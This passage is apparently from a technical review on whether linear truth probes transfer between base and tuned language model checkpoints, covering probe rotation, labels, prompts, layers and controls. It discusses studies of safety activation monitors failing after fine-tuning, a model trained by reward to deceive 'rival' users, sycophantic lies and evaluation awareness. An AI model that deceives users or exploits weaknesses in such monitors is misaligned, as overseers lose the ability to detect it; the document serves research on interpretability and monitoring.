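| False, Asia | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

In the tuned model, the first coordinate depends only on the region. The frozen probe therefore labels both statements about Asia true and both about Europe false, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, which is chance level. A refitted probe uses the second coordinate and gets all four right.

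Other changes to the tuned model would give different results.

| Change | Frozen accuracy | Frozen AUROC | Refitted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90° | 50% | 0.5 | 100% |
| Rotation by 180° | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 3 added to the first coordinate | 50% | 1 | 100% |
| First coordinate set to 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |

Only the last change removes the information about truth. After the third change, the frozen probe labels every statement as true but still ranks every true statement above every false one.

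Real rotations are usually smaller, and a small rotation does little damage. If true and false statements form two round clouds of equal size, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart, a probe at an angle $\theta$ to the new truth direction has

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe that starts at 0.93 falls to 0.90 after a rotation of 30°, to 0.77 after 60° and to 0.5 after 90°.

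Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, checked this with probes for harmful requests instead of truth. He trained them on four base models and applied them unchanged to a distilled reasoning model and an instruct model built on each. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Distillation also rotated 38 directions unrelated to safety, mostly by similar amounts. A 30° angle between two truth directions is therefore poor evidence that tuning affected truth in particular.

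Frozen probes don't always work this well after a model is updated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested four kinds of safety probe on two instruct models before and after further fine-tuning. After LoRA fine-tuning, 43% of the frozen probes lost at least 0.05 in AUROC. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so most of the information was still there but represented differently.

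The difference between frozen and refitted scores doesn't measure how much has moved. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a model through reinforcement learning on code, probing for which of several listed tasks belonged to a named item. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 and the refitted probe's from 0.864 to 0.792. They warn against attributing 0.072 of the frozen probe's loss to missing information and the other 0.078 to rotation. A shift in the average activation can also hurt a frozen probe, and a refitted probe can miss information that has moved to another layer or is no longer encoded linearly.

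### What the labels stand for

A probe's training labels can indicate whether a statement is true or whether the model's own answer was correct. Labels for whether a statement is true are better for comparing two checkpoints, because the statements and labels stay the same for both. If a base model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and its tuned version gets 700, at least 200 of the "own answer correct" labels change. The two models may also word their answers differently, in which case the probes are trained on different texts as well as different labels.

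Correctness labels also tend to coincide with the model's opinion of its own answer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated the two in four instruct models. For each question, Lu took one right and one wrong answer from the same model, asked the model whether each was correct, and looked at the cases where it was mistaken. Lu then trained probes on correctness alone, using maths questions, and tested them on film questions, and vice versa. In all eight comparisons, the probes tended to follow the model's judgement rather than the facts, scoring wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected.

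Lu kept only confident judgements on questions the model got right some of the time, so these results don't show how common the problem is in ordinary data. But if tuning makes a model more likely to endorse its own answers, a correctness probe's results could change even if the model's representation of the facts does not.

### When truth coincides with something else

Even labels for truth in the world can coincide with another property of the training prompts. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (September 2026) shows this with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

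When the user is an ally, the true bit always matches the answer the game requires. A probe trained only on allies could be tracking either one, and testing it on more allies can't show which. The paper calls this perfect aliasing. When the user is a rival, the two labels are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of $a$ for the true bit has an AUROC of $1-a$ for the required answer.

In a Gemma 2 9B model that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals, probes trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when the user was a rival. Probes trained on both kinds of user scored 1.000, which shows that the bit was still available, although the first result alone would suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth. The prompt states the bit, so these probes may have been detecting a stored copy of it. They also had about twice as many training examples, and the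 paper has no run with equal numbers, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole gain.

The same problem could affect an ordinary comparison. Suppose the prompt asks whether a statement is true, and the instruct model answers nearly every training example correctly. Its refitted probe might then track the answer the model is about to give, while the probe of a less accurate base model tracks truth. On statements the instruct model answers incorrectly, its probe would give the opposite of the correct label, and tuning would seem to have changed how the model represents truth. To prevent this, the training set needs examples where the model's answer differs from the truth. The answer symbols should also vary, as in the game, where the letters that stand for 0 and 1 change on every trial.

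Refitting a probe can create differences even when the model's weights are identical. The paper gave an instructed Llama 3.1 8B model 14 versions of the system prompt and trained a probe on allies for each version. When tested with rivals, these refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. For one version, both probes were perfect on allies, but with rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

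A frozen probe can also mislead. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe fitted on the stated-bit game and then frozen scored as low as 0.282, although refitted probes reached 1.000. Researchers should therefore report both frozen and refitted results and, if they disagree, check for aliasing before concluding that the model has changed.

### The prompt around the statement

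*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (April 2026) compared truth directions in the same instruct models when statements appeared alone and when they were placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the two directions were almost orthogonal. Frozen probes trained on the bare statements also lost much of their AUROC on the instructed ones at some layers. Replacing the final colon with a full stop gave similar results, so the last token wasn't the cause. However, directions from several differently worded instructions were closely aligned with one another.

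If a researcher gives the base model bare statements but asks the instruct model questions, the probes could differ even if tuning had no effect.

Added context has a similar effect. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared truth vectors with and without a passage of text in four instruct models. For each statement, they took the activation just before the model gave the true verdict and subtracted the activation just before it gave the false one. The angle between the two vectors never reached zero. It was close to 90° in early layers, fell sharply in the middle layers and then levelled off or rose again.

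Context also changed the vectors' length. In the last layer, the average ratio of squared lengths ranged from 0.85 to 1.34, depending on the model and dataset. To check whether the passage's meaning mattered, Adarsh and colleagues replaced the passage with random characters, shuffled words or unrelated articles. In the two larger models, the relevant passage usually rotated the vectors more than random text did, but in the two smaller ones it often didn't. Some of the rotation therefore comes from adding any text at all, and a chat template also adds text. The angles are probably larger than those between average truth directions, because each angle is measured from single activations, and noise pushes such angles towards 90°.

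Unsupervised probes are especially sensitive to the prompt. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without truth labels, using two versions of each prompt that give opposite answers. If the probe assigns them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, training minimises

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving both a probability of 0.5. Any prominent feature that differs consistently between the versions can satisfy both terms, even if it is unrelated to truth.

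Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, added one random word to half of their prompts about film reviews and a different word to the rest. On Mistral 7B, CCS then had an accuracy of only 0.53, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression with labels. Both versions of a prompt contain the same word, so the word alone can't distinguish them. Laurito and colleagues suggest that the model also represents combinations such as "positive review, and the word is banana", which differ between the two versions. Grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately raised CCS accuracy to 0.77. Mixing prompt templates in a dataset could make CCS fail in the same way as the random words did.

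### The token position

Researchers often specify a token position by counting back from the end of the prompt, such as three tokens before the last. These offsets aren't comparable across chat templates. *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that Llama's template opens the assistant's turn with a longer header than Gemma's does, so the same offset falls on different kinds of token. The mismatch is worse with a base model, because raw text has no header and the same offset may fall inside the statement.

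Choosing a token by its role, such as the full stop that ends the statement, is safer. A model's activations at one position can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. A question or assistant header after the statement therefore doesn't change the activations at its full stop, though a system prompt or user header before the statement can still change them.

A probe at the last position of the prompt can show what information is available when the model produces its answer, but it can also pick up the answer itself. Laubrock probed his authorship texts both at the last position and over the tokens of the text, which helps to distinguish a change in how a model represents a text from a change in how it answers. He gave both checkpoints the same raw prompt. This keeps the tokens identical but, as with calibration, tests the instruct model outside its usual format.

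### The layer

Early layers may not represent truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained probes in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. At layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on the simple statements but had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated ones. In the middle layers, they worked on both. For arithmetic, probes could detect truth only in even later layers. If tuning shifts these stages by a few layers, comparing models at one fixed layer can make the shift look like a change in how well they represent truth.

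Testing every layer and reporting the best one also inflates the score. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.75 at all 32 layers and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 0.81 on average. In practice, neighbouring layers have similar errors, so the inflation is smaller. It still biases a frozen comparison, because choosing the best layer on the base model inflates that model's score much more than the tuned model's. The probe then seems to transfer worse than it does.

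The remedy is to choose the layer without looking at the test data. Tsatsos held out one group of training prompts at a time and chose the layer where probes trained on the other groups best predicted the held-out group. Laubrock compared models at a fixed depth, two thirds of the way through the network. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) chose layers by the probe's score on its own training data, then checked that choice by leaving out one topic at a time. A plot of the probe's results at every layer for both checkpoints is also worth publishing.

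### Scaling and the type of probe

Some activation coordinates are much larger than others, so researchers usually standardise them by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. With a frozen probe, they must choose which model's means and deviations to use. Tsatsos kept the base model's values, which tests the probe as someone would reuse it. Laubrock standardised each checkpoint with its own values, which tests only whether the direction carries over. In the earlier example where tuning added 3 to the first coordinate, Laubrock's method would restore the frozen probe to 100%. This method requires the same mix of true and false statements for both models, because a sample with more true statements has a different mean.

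Scaling affects angles even more. Without scaling, a few very large coordinates dominate the angle, and in one of Tsatsos's model families the cosine between the base and successor directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts he held out.

The difference between the average activation on true statements and the average on false ones has no settings to adjust, so it is a good choice of probe for comparing directions. Logistic regression often separates the classes better, but it needs a penalty on large weights, and the same penalty can affect two checkpoints differently if the activations aren't standardised. For example, if tuning doubles the size of the activations, weights half as large give the same scores, and a penalty on squared weights falls to a quarter. The tuned model's probe can then fit chance patterns in the training data more easily.

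### Held-out topics

A random split can put "Paris is in France" in the training set and "Paris is in Italy" in the test set. Both statements should be in the same set, and the test set should also include whole topics that are absent from the training set.

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The probe was 82% accurate on other questions from the same set but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where chance was 50%. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on unseen kinds of task to about 70%. If a researcher trains and tests probes on a single dataset, a difference between two checkpoints may reflect features of that dataset rather than anything about truth.

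### Controls

Several inexpensive checks can catch the remaining problems.

- **Shuffled labels.** A refitted probe trained on randomly reassigned labels should score about 0.5 on held-out data. A consistently higher score points to a leak between training and test. Laubrock shuffled labels within each group of related texts, so the groups themselves couldn't give the answer away.
- **A classifier that sees only the text.** Tsatsos trained one on short character sequences. On prompts designed so that alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe requests, it scored an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.88 to 0.93 for the base models' probes. On prompts from other sources, the text classifier scored 0.64 and the probes 0.67 to 0.84. This control matters particularly for frozen probes. The words are the same for both checkpoints, so a probe that mainly detects words could transfer very well and make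 it look as if the models share a truth direction.
- **Equal training sizes.** Both probes should have the same statements in the same proportions. If the labels depend on the models' own answers, the researcher should cut the larger set to match the smaller one.
- **A new threshold for each model.** A frozen probe's scores can shift while its ranking stays almost the same. At the default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming requests in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones, yet AUROC on that test set changed by at most 0.042. The researcher should set the threshold on separate labelled statements for each checkpoint.
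- **AUROC beside accuracy.** AUROC shows whether the ranking survived, and accuracy at the original threshold shows whether the probe would still work if someone reused it as it is.

Probes are often almost perfect on simple statements, so a comparison can miss a real loss. Laubrock measures separation with d′, which he calculates from AUROC. This d′ can't exceed 3.64 with 100 pairs of statements or 4.54 with 748 pairs, so two models at the maximum may still differ in how well they separate true from false.

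Harder statements leave more room for a difference to appear. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found an AUROC of 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for statements about how many of five cities are in a given country. But a tuned model may do better on such statements simply because it counts better. The comparison should therefore also include the simple statements and report each model's own accuracy on both kinds.

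### Comparing a probe with the model's answers

Researchers often compare a probe's accuracy with the accuracy of the model's answers and treat any gap as knowledge that the model has but doesn't use. This comparison favours the probe, which learns from labelled examples, while the model usually answers without any.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) reports an early example of a probe outperforming a model's own answers. On a set of true and false claims, the answers of GPT-J, an open model from 2021, were 50.4% accurate, while a probe was 71.0% accurate. But after the researchers fine-tuned another model, GPT-2 XL, on correct answers, the fine-tuned model's answers were more accurate than a probe on the original model by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two datasets, and less accurate by 1.7 points on a third. Much of a probe's advantage may therefore come from its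 training.

This affects base models more than tuned ones. SFT trains a model to answer questions, so the gap between the probe and the model's answers can shrink after tuning even if the internal representation stays the same.

A probe can also be more accurate than the model's answers even when the model's output scores contain the same information. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example with two possible answers, which can be adapted to true and false. Suppose a model always gives "False" a score of 0, and gives "True" a score of −1 for true statements and −2 for false ones. It always answers "False", so it gets every true statement wrong, and a probe can get them all right. But the score for "True" also separates true statements from false ones perfectly.

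A comparison is fairer if the labelled examples used to train the probe are also used to interpret the model's output. The simplest method is to use those examples to set a threshold on the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False". A researcher can also train a second classifier on the output scores alone. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model at the end of pretraining. On questions the model had answered wrongly, the classifier trained on output scores was 18.1% accurate and the one trained on the final internal state was 14.0% accurate. With 193 errors and few training examples, that difference could easily be due to chance, but the result provides no evidence that the final state held usable information missing from the output.

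## What probe comparisons between checkpoints have found

Few studies have probed a model for truth both before and after tuning. In those that have, probes for plain facts carry over well from base models to tuned ones, but probes for sycophantic lies did not in the one study that tested them.

### Plain facts

Du and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, AI2's Tülu 3 SFT model and Meta's instruct model. The two tuned models were trained separately from the same base, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning. The researchers also compared the base and instruct versions of Mistral 7B v0.3.

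They used Marks and Tegmark's subtraction probe at a fixed layer and the last token. The main text describes prompts with four worked examples, two true and two false. According to an appendix, however, the directions came from bare statements, and the examples were used only for steering. Either way, the models evidently read the same raw text, so the chat template can't explain any difference.

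They measured the probe's accuracy on each of six topics after training it on the other five. The table gives the results for Llama, in percent.

| Topic | Base, own probe | SFT, own probe | SFT, base probe | Instruct, own probe | Instruct, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish words | 97.2 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
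| Animal classes | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Element symbols | 92.0 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Science facts | 77.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

On average, the frozen base probe was more accurate than the tuned model's own probe by 0.7 points for SFT and 0.6 for instruct. In Mistral, its advantage was 1.9 points. The truth directions of the three Llama models had high cosine similarity on both datasets the paper plots.

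The cities row shows why probe accuracy and the truth direction should be examined separately. The base model's direction was 81% accurate on the base model and 96% on the instruct model. Since the direction was the same, the activations must have changed. Tuning may have moved true and false statements further apart or shifted them all relative to the probe's threshold, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

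Du and colleagues then added the direction to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model judged a statement as "TRUE" or "FALSE". They scored the effect as a share of the largest possible change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). For example, if false statements start at an average of −0.8, a score of 0.9 means that steering moved the average to 0.82. In the instruct version of Llama, the model's own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88 across the six topics, and the base model's direction scored 0.66 to 0.90. The base direction therefore works in the tuned model for changing answers as well as for classifying statements.

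Refusal gave a different result. Removing the instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's refusal direction cut them only to 95%. The method can therefore detect a direction that tuning has changed, which makes the result for truth more convincing. The two comparisons aren't quite parallel, because the researchers fixed the layer for truth but searched all layers and token positions for the most effective refusal direction. If the search picked different layers or positions in different models, this would explain some of the difference between their refusal directions.

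One gap in the evidence that tuning preserves truth directions concerns facts that appear in the tuning data, where tuning might have the most effect. Du and colleagues built a set of 200 true and false statements from the Tülu data, but their truth-probe tables don't include it. They used it only to test where the models store facts, by swapping activations between a true and a false statement and recording which swaps change the answer. The resulting maps correlated at 0.998 between the base and instruct versions of Llama and at 0.997 between base and SFT.

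The second gap is an SFT version of Mistral that the researchers probed but dropped because its performance was no better than guessing. If this means the probe failed, the paper left out a case in which tuning didn't preserve a usable truth direction. But the model may just have been poor at the task. On one set of negated statements, it gave "TRUE" an average of 78% for false ones.

Du and colleagues also tested only short, unambiguous statements in raw text, in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their results don't show whether truth directions persist after tuning in larger models or inside a chat template.

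### Sycophantic lies

Ying and colleagues asked each model science questions from MMLU, then asked each question again, adding the biography of an invented expert who named an answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the reply as a sycophantic lie. In the matching honest case, the expert named the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

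Probes trained on other kinds of truth, such as empirical and fictional facts, detected sycophantic lies less well in the chat versions of Llama (AUROC 0.62 for 70B and 0.59 for 8B) than in the base versions (0.74 for both). The paper concludes that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from that of other falsehoods. At least three measurement differences could contribute to the gap.

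The labels come from each model's own answers, so the base and chat models were tested on different questions. The 70B chat model switched its answer on 8.5% of questions, and did so more often when its original answer was wrong. When the original answer was wrong, the "honest" reply is false, and a good probe for factual truth should give it a low score. A different share of such pairs in the base model's set would change the AUROC even if the two models represented truth identically. Ying and colleagues got similar results using only questions the model had originally answered correctly, but they published this check for the 70B chat model and not for its base version.

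Format is another possible cause. The factual statements appear as replies to "Please tell me a fact", while the lies appear as answers to exam questions. The paper doesn't state whether the base models read plain "User" and "Assistant" labels or the full chat template. Even with the same format, a chat model may distinguish between the two tasks more sharply than a base model does. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that factual truth directions are more sensitive to an added instruction than arithmetic ones are. Ordinary MMLU answers, with no expert in the prompt, would make a good control, because if a probe trained on facts also worked less well on those answers after tuning, sycophancy would not be the reason.

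The result also depends on how strongly the probe's training penalizes large weights. In the two Qwen pairs, the gap appeared only when the researchers made this penalty 10,000 times stronger than in their main experiments.

After tuning, probes trained on other kinds of truth transferred less well to sycophantic lies, but this doesn't mean that the chat models lost the information. In the 70B chat model, a probe trained on sycophantic lies had an AUROC above 0.95, and one trained on all kinds of truth together did about as well.

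### How both findings can hold

A modest change in geometry could leave factual probes intact while damaging their transfer to sycophantic lies. Suppose a perfectly aligned probe would have an AUROC of 0.95. By the earlier formula for rotated probes, a probe at an angle $\theta$ to the best direction then has

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(1.645\cos\theta)$$

The AUROC barely changes with $\theta$ near 0° and changes fastest near 90°. The table shows how the same 15° change affects a factual probe in each case.

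| What the factual probe has to detect | Angle before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 0° → 15° | 0.95 → 0.94 |
| Sycophantic lies | 67° → 82° | 0.74 → 0.59 |

The second row reproduces the 8B result from Ying and colleagues. In a study such as Du and colleagues', the first row would look like complete preservation. All the rotations Tsatsos measured for harmful requests were larger than 15°. A fall from 0.74 to 0.59 therefore doesn't require a large reorganisation.

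Angles themselves can mislead, because activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along most others. Ying and colleagues correct for this by weighting the cosine between two probes $w_A$ and $w_B$ by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, the cosine weighted by activation variance is 0.98, and the two probes rank statements almost identically. In the 70B chat model, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A low ordinary cosine between two checkpoints' probes is therefore weak evidence that the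 probes would disagree.

AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, provide the most carefully controlled example of a direction that persists while its relation to truth changes. They gave OLMo 2 32B political claims posted by invented people and varied only the poster's job. They used the same prompt, with four worked examples, for all four checkpoints from the base model to the final one. They then computed a "status" direction, from higher-status to lower-status jobs, and a truth direction, from true to false claims.

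The status direction stayed largely the same through tuning, with a cosine of 0.69 to 0.76 to the base model's version in the later layers. In the base model it pointed slightly away from "false", with a cosine of −0.24, but after SFT this opposition was gone. Adding the status direction pushed the base model's answers towards "true" and the final model's towards "false", by about the same amounts as changing the poster's job did. The effect on answers was under one percentage point and appeared only in models tuned with the Tülu 3 recipe. But the researchers fixed their predictions in advance, confirmed them on 400 new claims and compared the status direction with 40 random ones. A probe for job status was about 100% accurate at every stage, so probe accuracy alone would have suggested that nothing had changed.

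### Where in training the change happens

In that lineage, the change appeared at SFT. Ravulapalli and Chadha found their largest change at the same step in OLMo 2 7B. Their prompts list several items, each with its own task, followed by distracting text and a question about one item. The probe identifies that item's task from the activations, so it measures memory for facts stated in the prompt rather than knowledge of the world.

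Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT and then levelled off. The model's recall failures fell from 194 to 58 in 400 trials after SFT, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. SFT raised the model's accuracy by 34 percentage points and the probe's by 17, so much of the model's improvement may come from better use of information the probe could already read in the base model. The test data for these stages aren't public, so other researchers can't yet check the figures.

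*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern for a different concept, whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In Olmo 3 7B and 32B, the directions for this concept after SFT, after DPO and in the reasoning-trained Think model had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another. Their cosine with the base model's direction was 0.72 at 7B and 0.83 at 32B. If truth directions behave similarly, comparing a base model with a reasoning model would mostly measure the effect of SFT.

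Reinforcement learning may have more effect when it starts directly from a base model. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed an Olmo 3 7B model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, with no SFT beforehand. Recall fell from 0.59 to 0.51, and they detected no trend in a probe refitted at each checkpoint. The comparison used 300 trials and five distinct checkpoints. With five points, a rank correlation is significant at the 5% level only if the values rise or fall at every step, so the test could easily have missed a real decline.

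However, in the same paper's comparison of frozen and refitted probes, the refitted probe's performance declined significantly. The p-values in that comparison imply seven checkpoints, so the two analyses evidently used different data, and the paper doesn't reconcile them. The safer conclusion is that recall fell and probe performance may have fallen too.

### More capable models have clearer truth directions

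*Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated versions of the same facts. It counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5, a lenient standard. The table gives the number of successful topics out of six.

| Model | Base | Chat or instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 | 6 |

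The paper attributes the pattern to the models' general ability. Tuning made almost no difference within each pair, but the choice of model made a large difference. A researcher who compared base Llama 2 13B with instruct Llama 3.1 70B could mistake a difference in ability for an effect of tuning.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured the effect of size more precisely, using only base models. With a million training labels, the error of their truth probes (1 − AUROC) fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 base model (0.5B) to 0.056 in the largest (72B), or by about 14% with each doubling in size. Larger models also needed far fewer labels. For a model with $N$ billion parameters and a probe with $D$ labels, they fitted

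$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

The formula predicts an AUROC of about 0.68 at 7B and 0.82 at 72B with 1,000 labels, and 0.90 and 0.94 with unlimited labels. A small training set can therefore make a modest difference between models look large. The formula's constants apply to a probe that reads every layer and token, and simpler probes need fewer labels.

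Comparing checkpoints of the same size doesn't fully remove this confound, because tuning can also make a model better at the task. AlDahoul and Zaki measured how strongly each model's answers separated false claims from true ones. In OLMo 2 32B, this separation rose from 0.79 in the base model to 1.46 in the final one (in probit units, which stretch probabilities near 0 and 1), and it also rose in every other family they tested. A probe may therefore improve after tuning because the model understands the statements better, even if tuning had no effect specific to truth. One control is to test the probe only on statements that both checkpoints judge correctly, though this also removes the hardest statements.

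### Correctness probes in reasoning models

None of these studies trains a truth probe on a checkpoint from before RLVR and applies it, without retraining, to the checkpoint after. Most probes of reasoning models instead predict whether the model's own answer is correct, which makes checkpoints harder to compare.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split long reasoning into chunks that each ended in an intermediate answer, and trained a probe to predict from the activations at the end of each chunk whether that answer was correct. The probes had AUROCs above 0.7 on maths and logic, both for R1-distilled models and for QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning. But their performance depended heavily on the subject. For the distilled Llama 8B, a probe trained on school maths had an AUROC of 0.82 on similar problems and 0.56 on logic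 puzzles.

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues also compared a reasoning model with an ordinary instruct model. On competition maths, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did much worse than one on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and they suggest that training on long reasoning improved the model's ability to check itself. The reasoning model was trained by distillation, so the result isn't evidence about RLVR. The two models also wrote different texts, with very different lengths, and the labels depended on which problems each model solved. Long reasoning often contains phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", and a probe could pick up the traces these leave in the activations.

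In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested a correctness probe on Qwen3 4B and 8B in thinking mode. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. A classifier that used only 11 features of the written text, such as how often the model backtracked, scored 0.78 on the 4B model and 0.77 on the 8B model. The probe's advantage was statistically reliable but smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had required in advance. If RLVR changes how a model writes, a correctness probe could improve for that reason alone.

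Their results also depended on how they trained the probe. They compared wrong solutions that one bad step had made unrecoverable with wrong solutions from which the model could still have reached the right answer. At 8B, one probe scored the unrecoverable solutions higher in 76% of pairs, and another probe on the same activations did so in 40%. Probe accuracy also depends on token position. In *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether unfinished reasoning would end correctly. The probes were about 55% accurate at arbitrary tokens and 69% at the ends of sentences. Fitting separate probes to clusters of similar sentences raised accuracy to about 78%.

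Controlling for format can remove the very difference a probe is meant to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a probe on Qwen3-14B distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive problems with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance after they removed the effects of the source dataset, the number of options and the response length. But each type of problem came from a single dataset, so removing the effect of the dataset also removed the differences between types. The original accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model represents types of reasoning, but the drop to chance doesn't rule it out.

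A fairer test of RLVR would use the same solutions and correctness labels for the checkpoints from before and after RLVR, with half the solutions written by each checkpoint. A text-only classifier would then score the same for both. A change in the refitted probe's AUROC would have to come from the activations, and a frozen probe would show whether the direction had moved.
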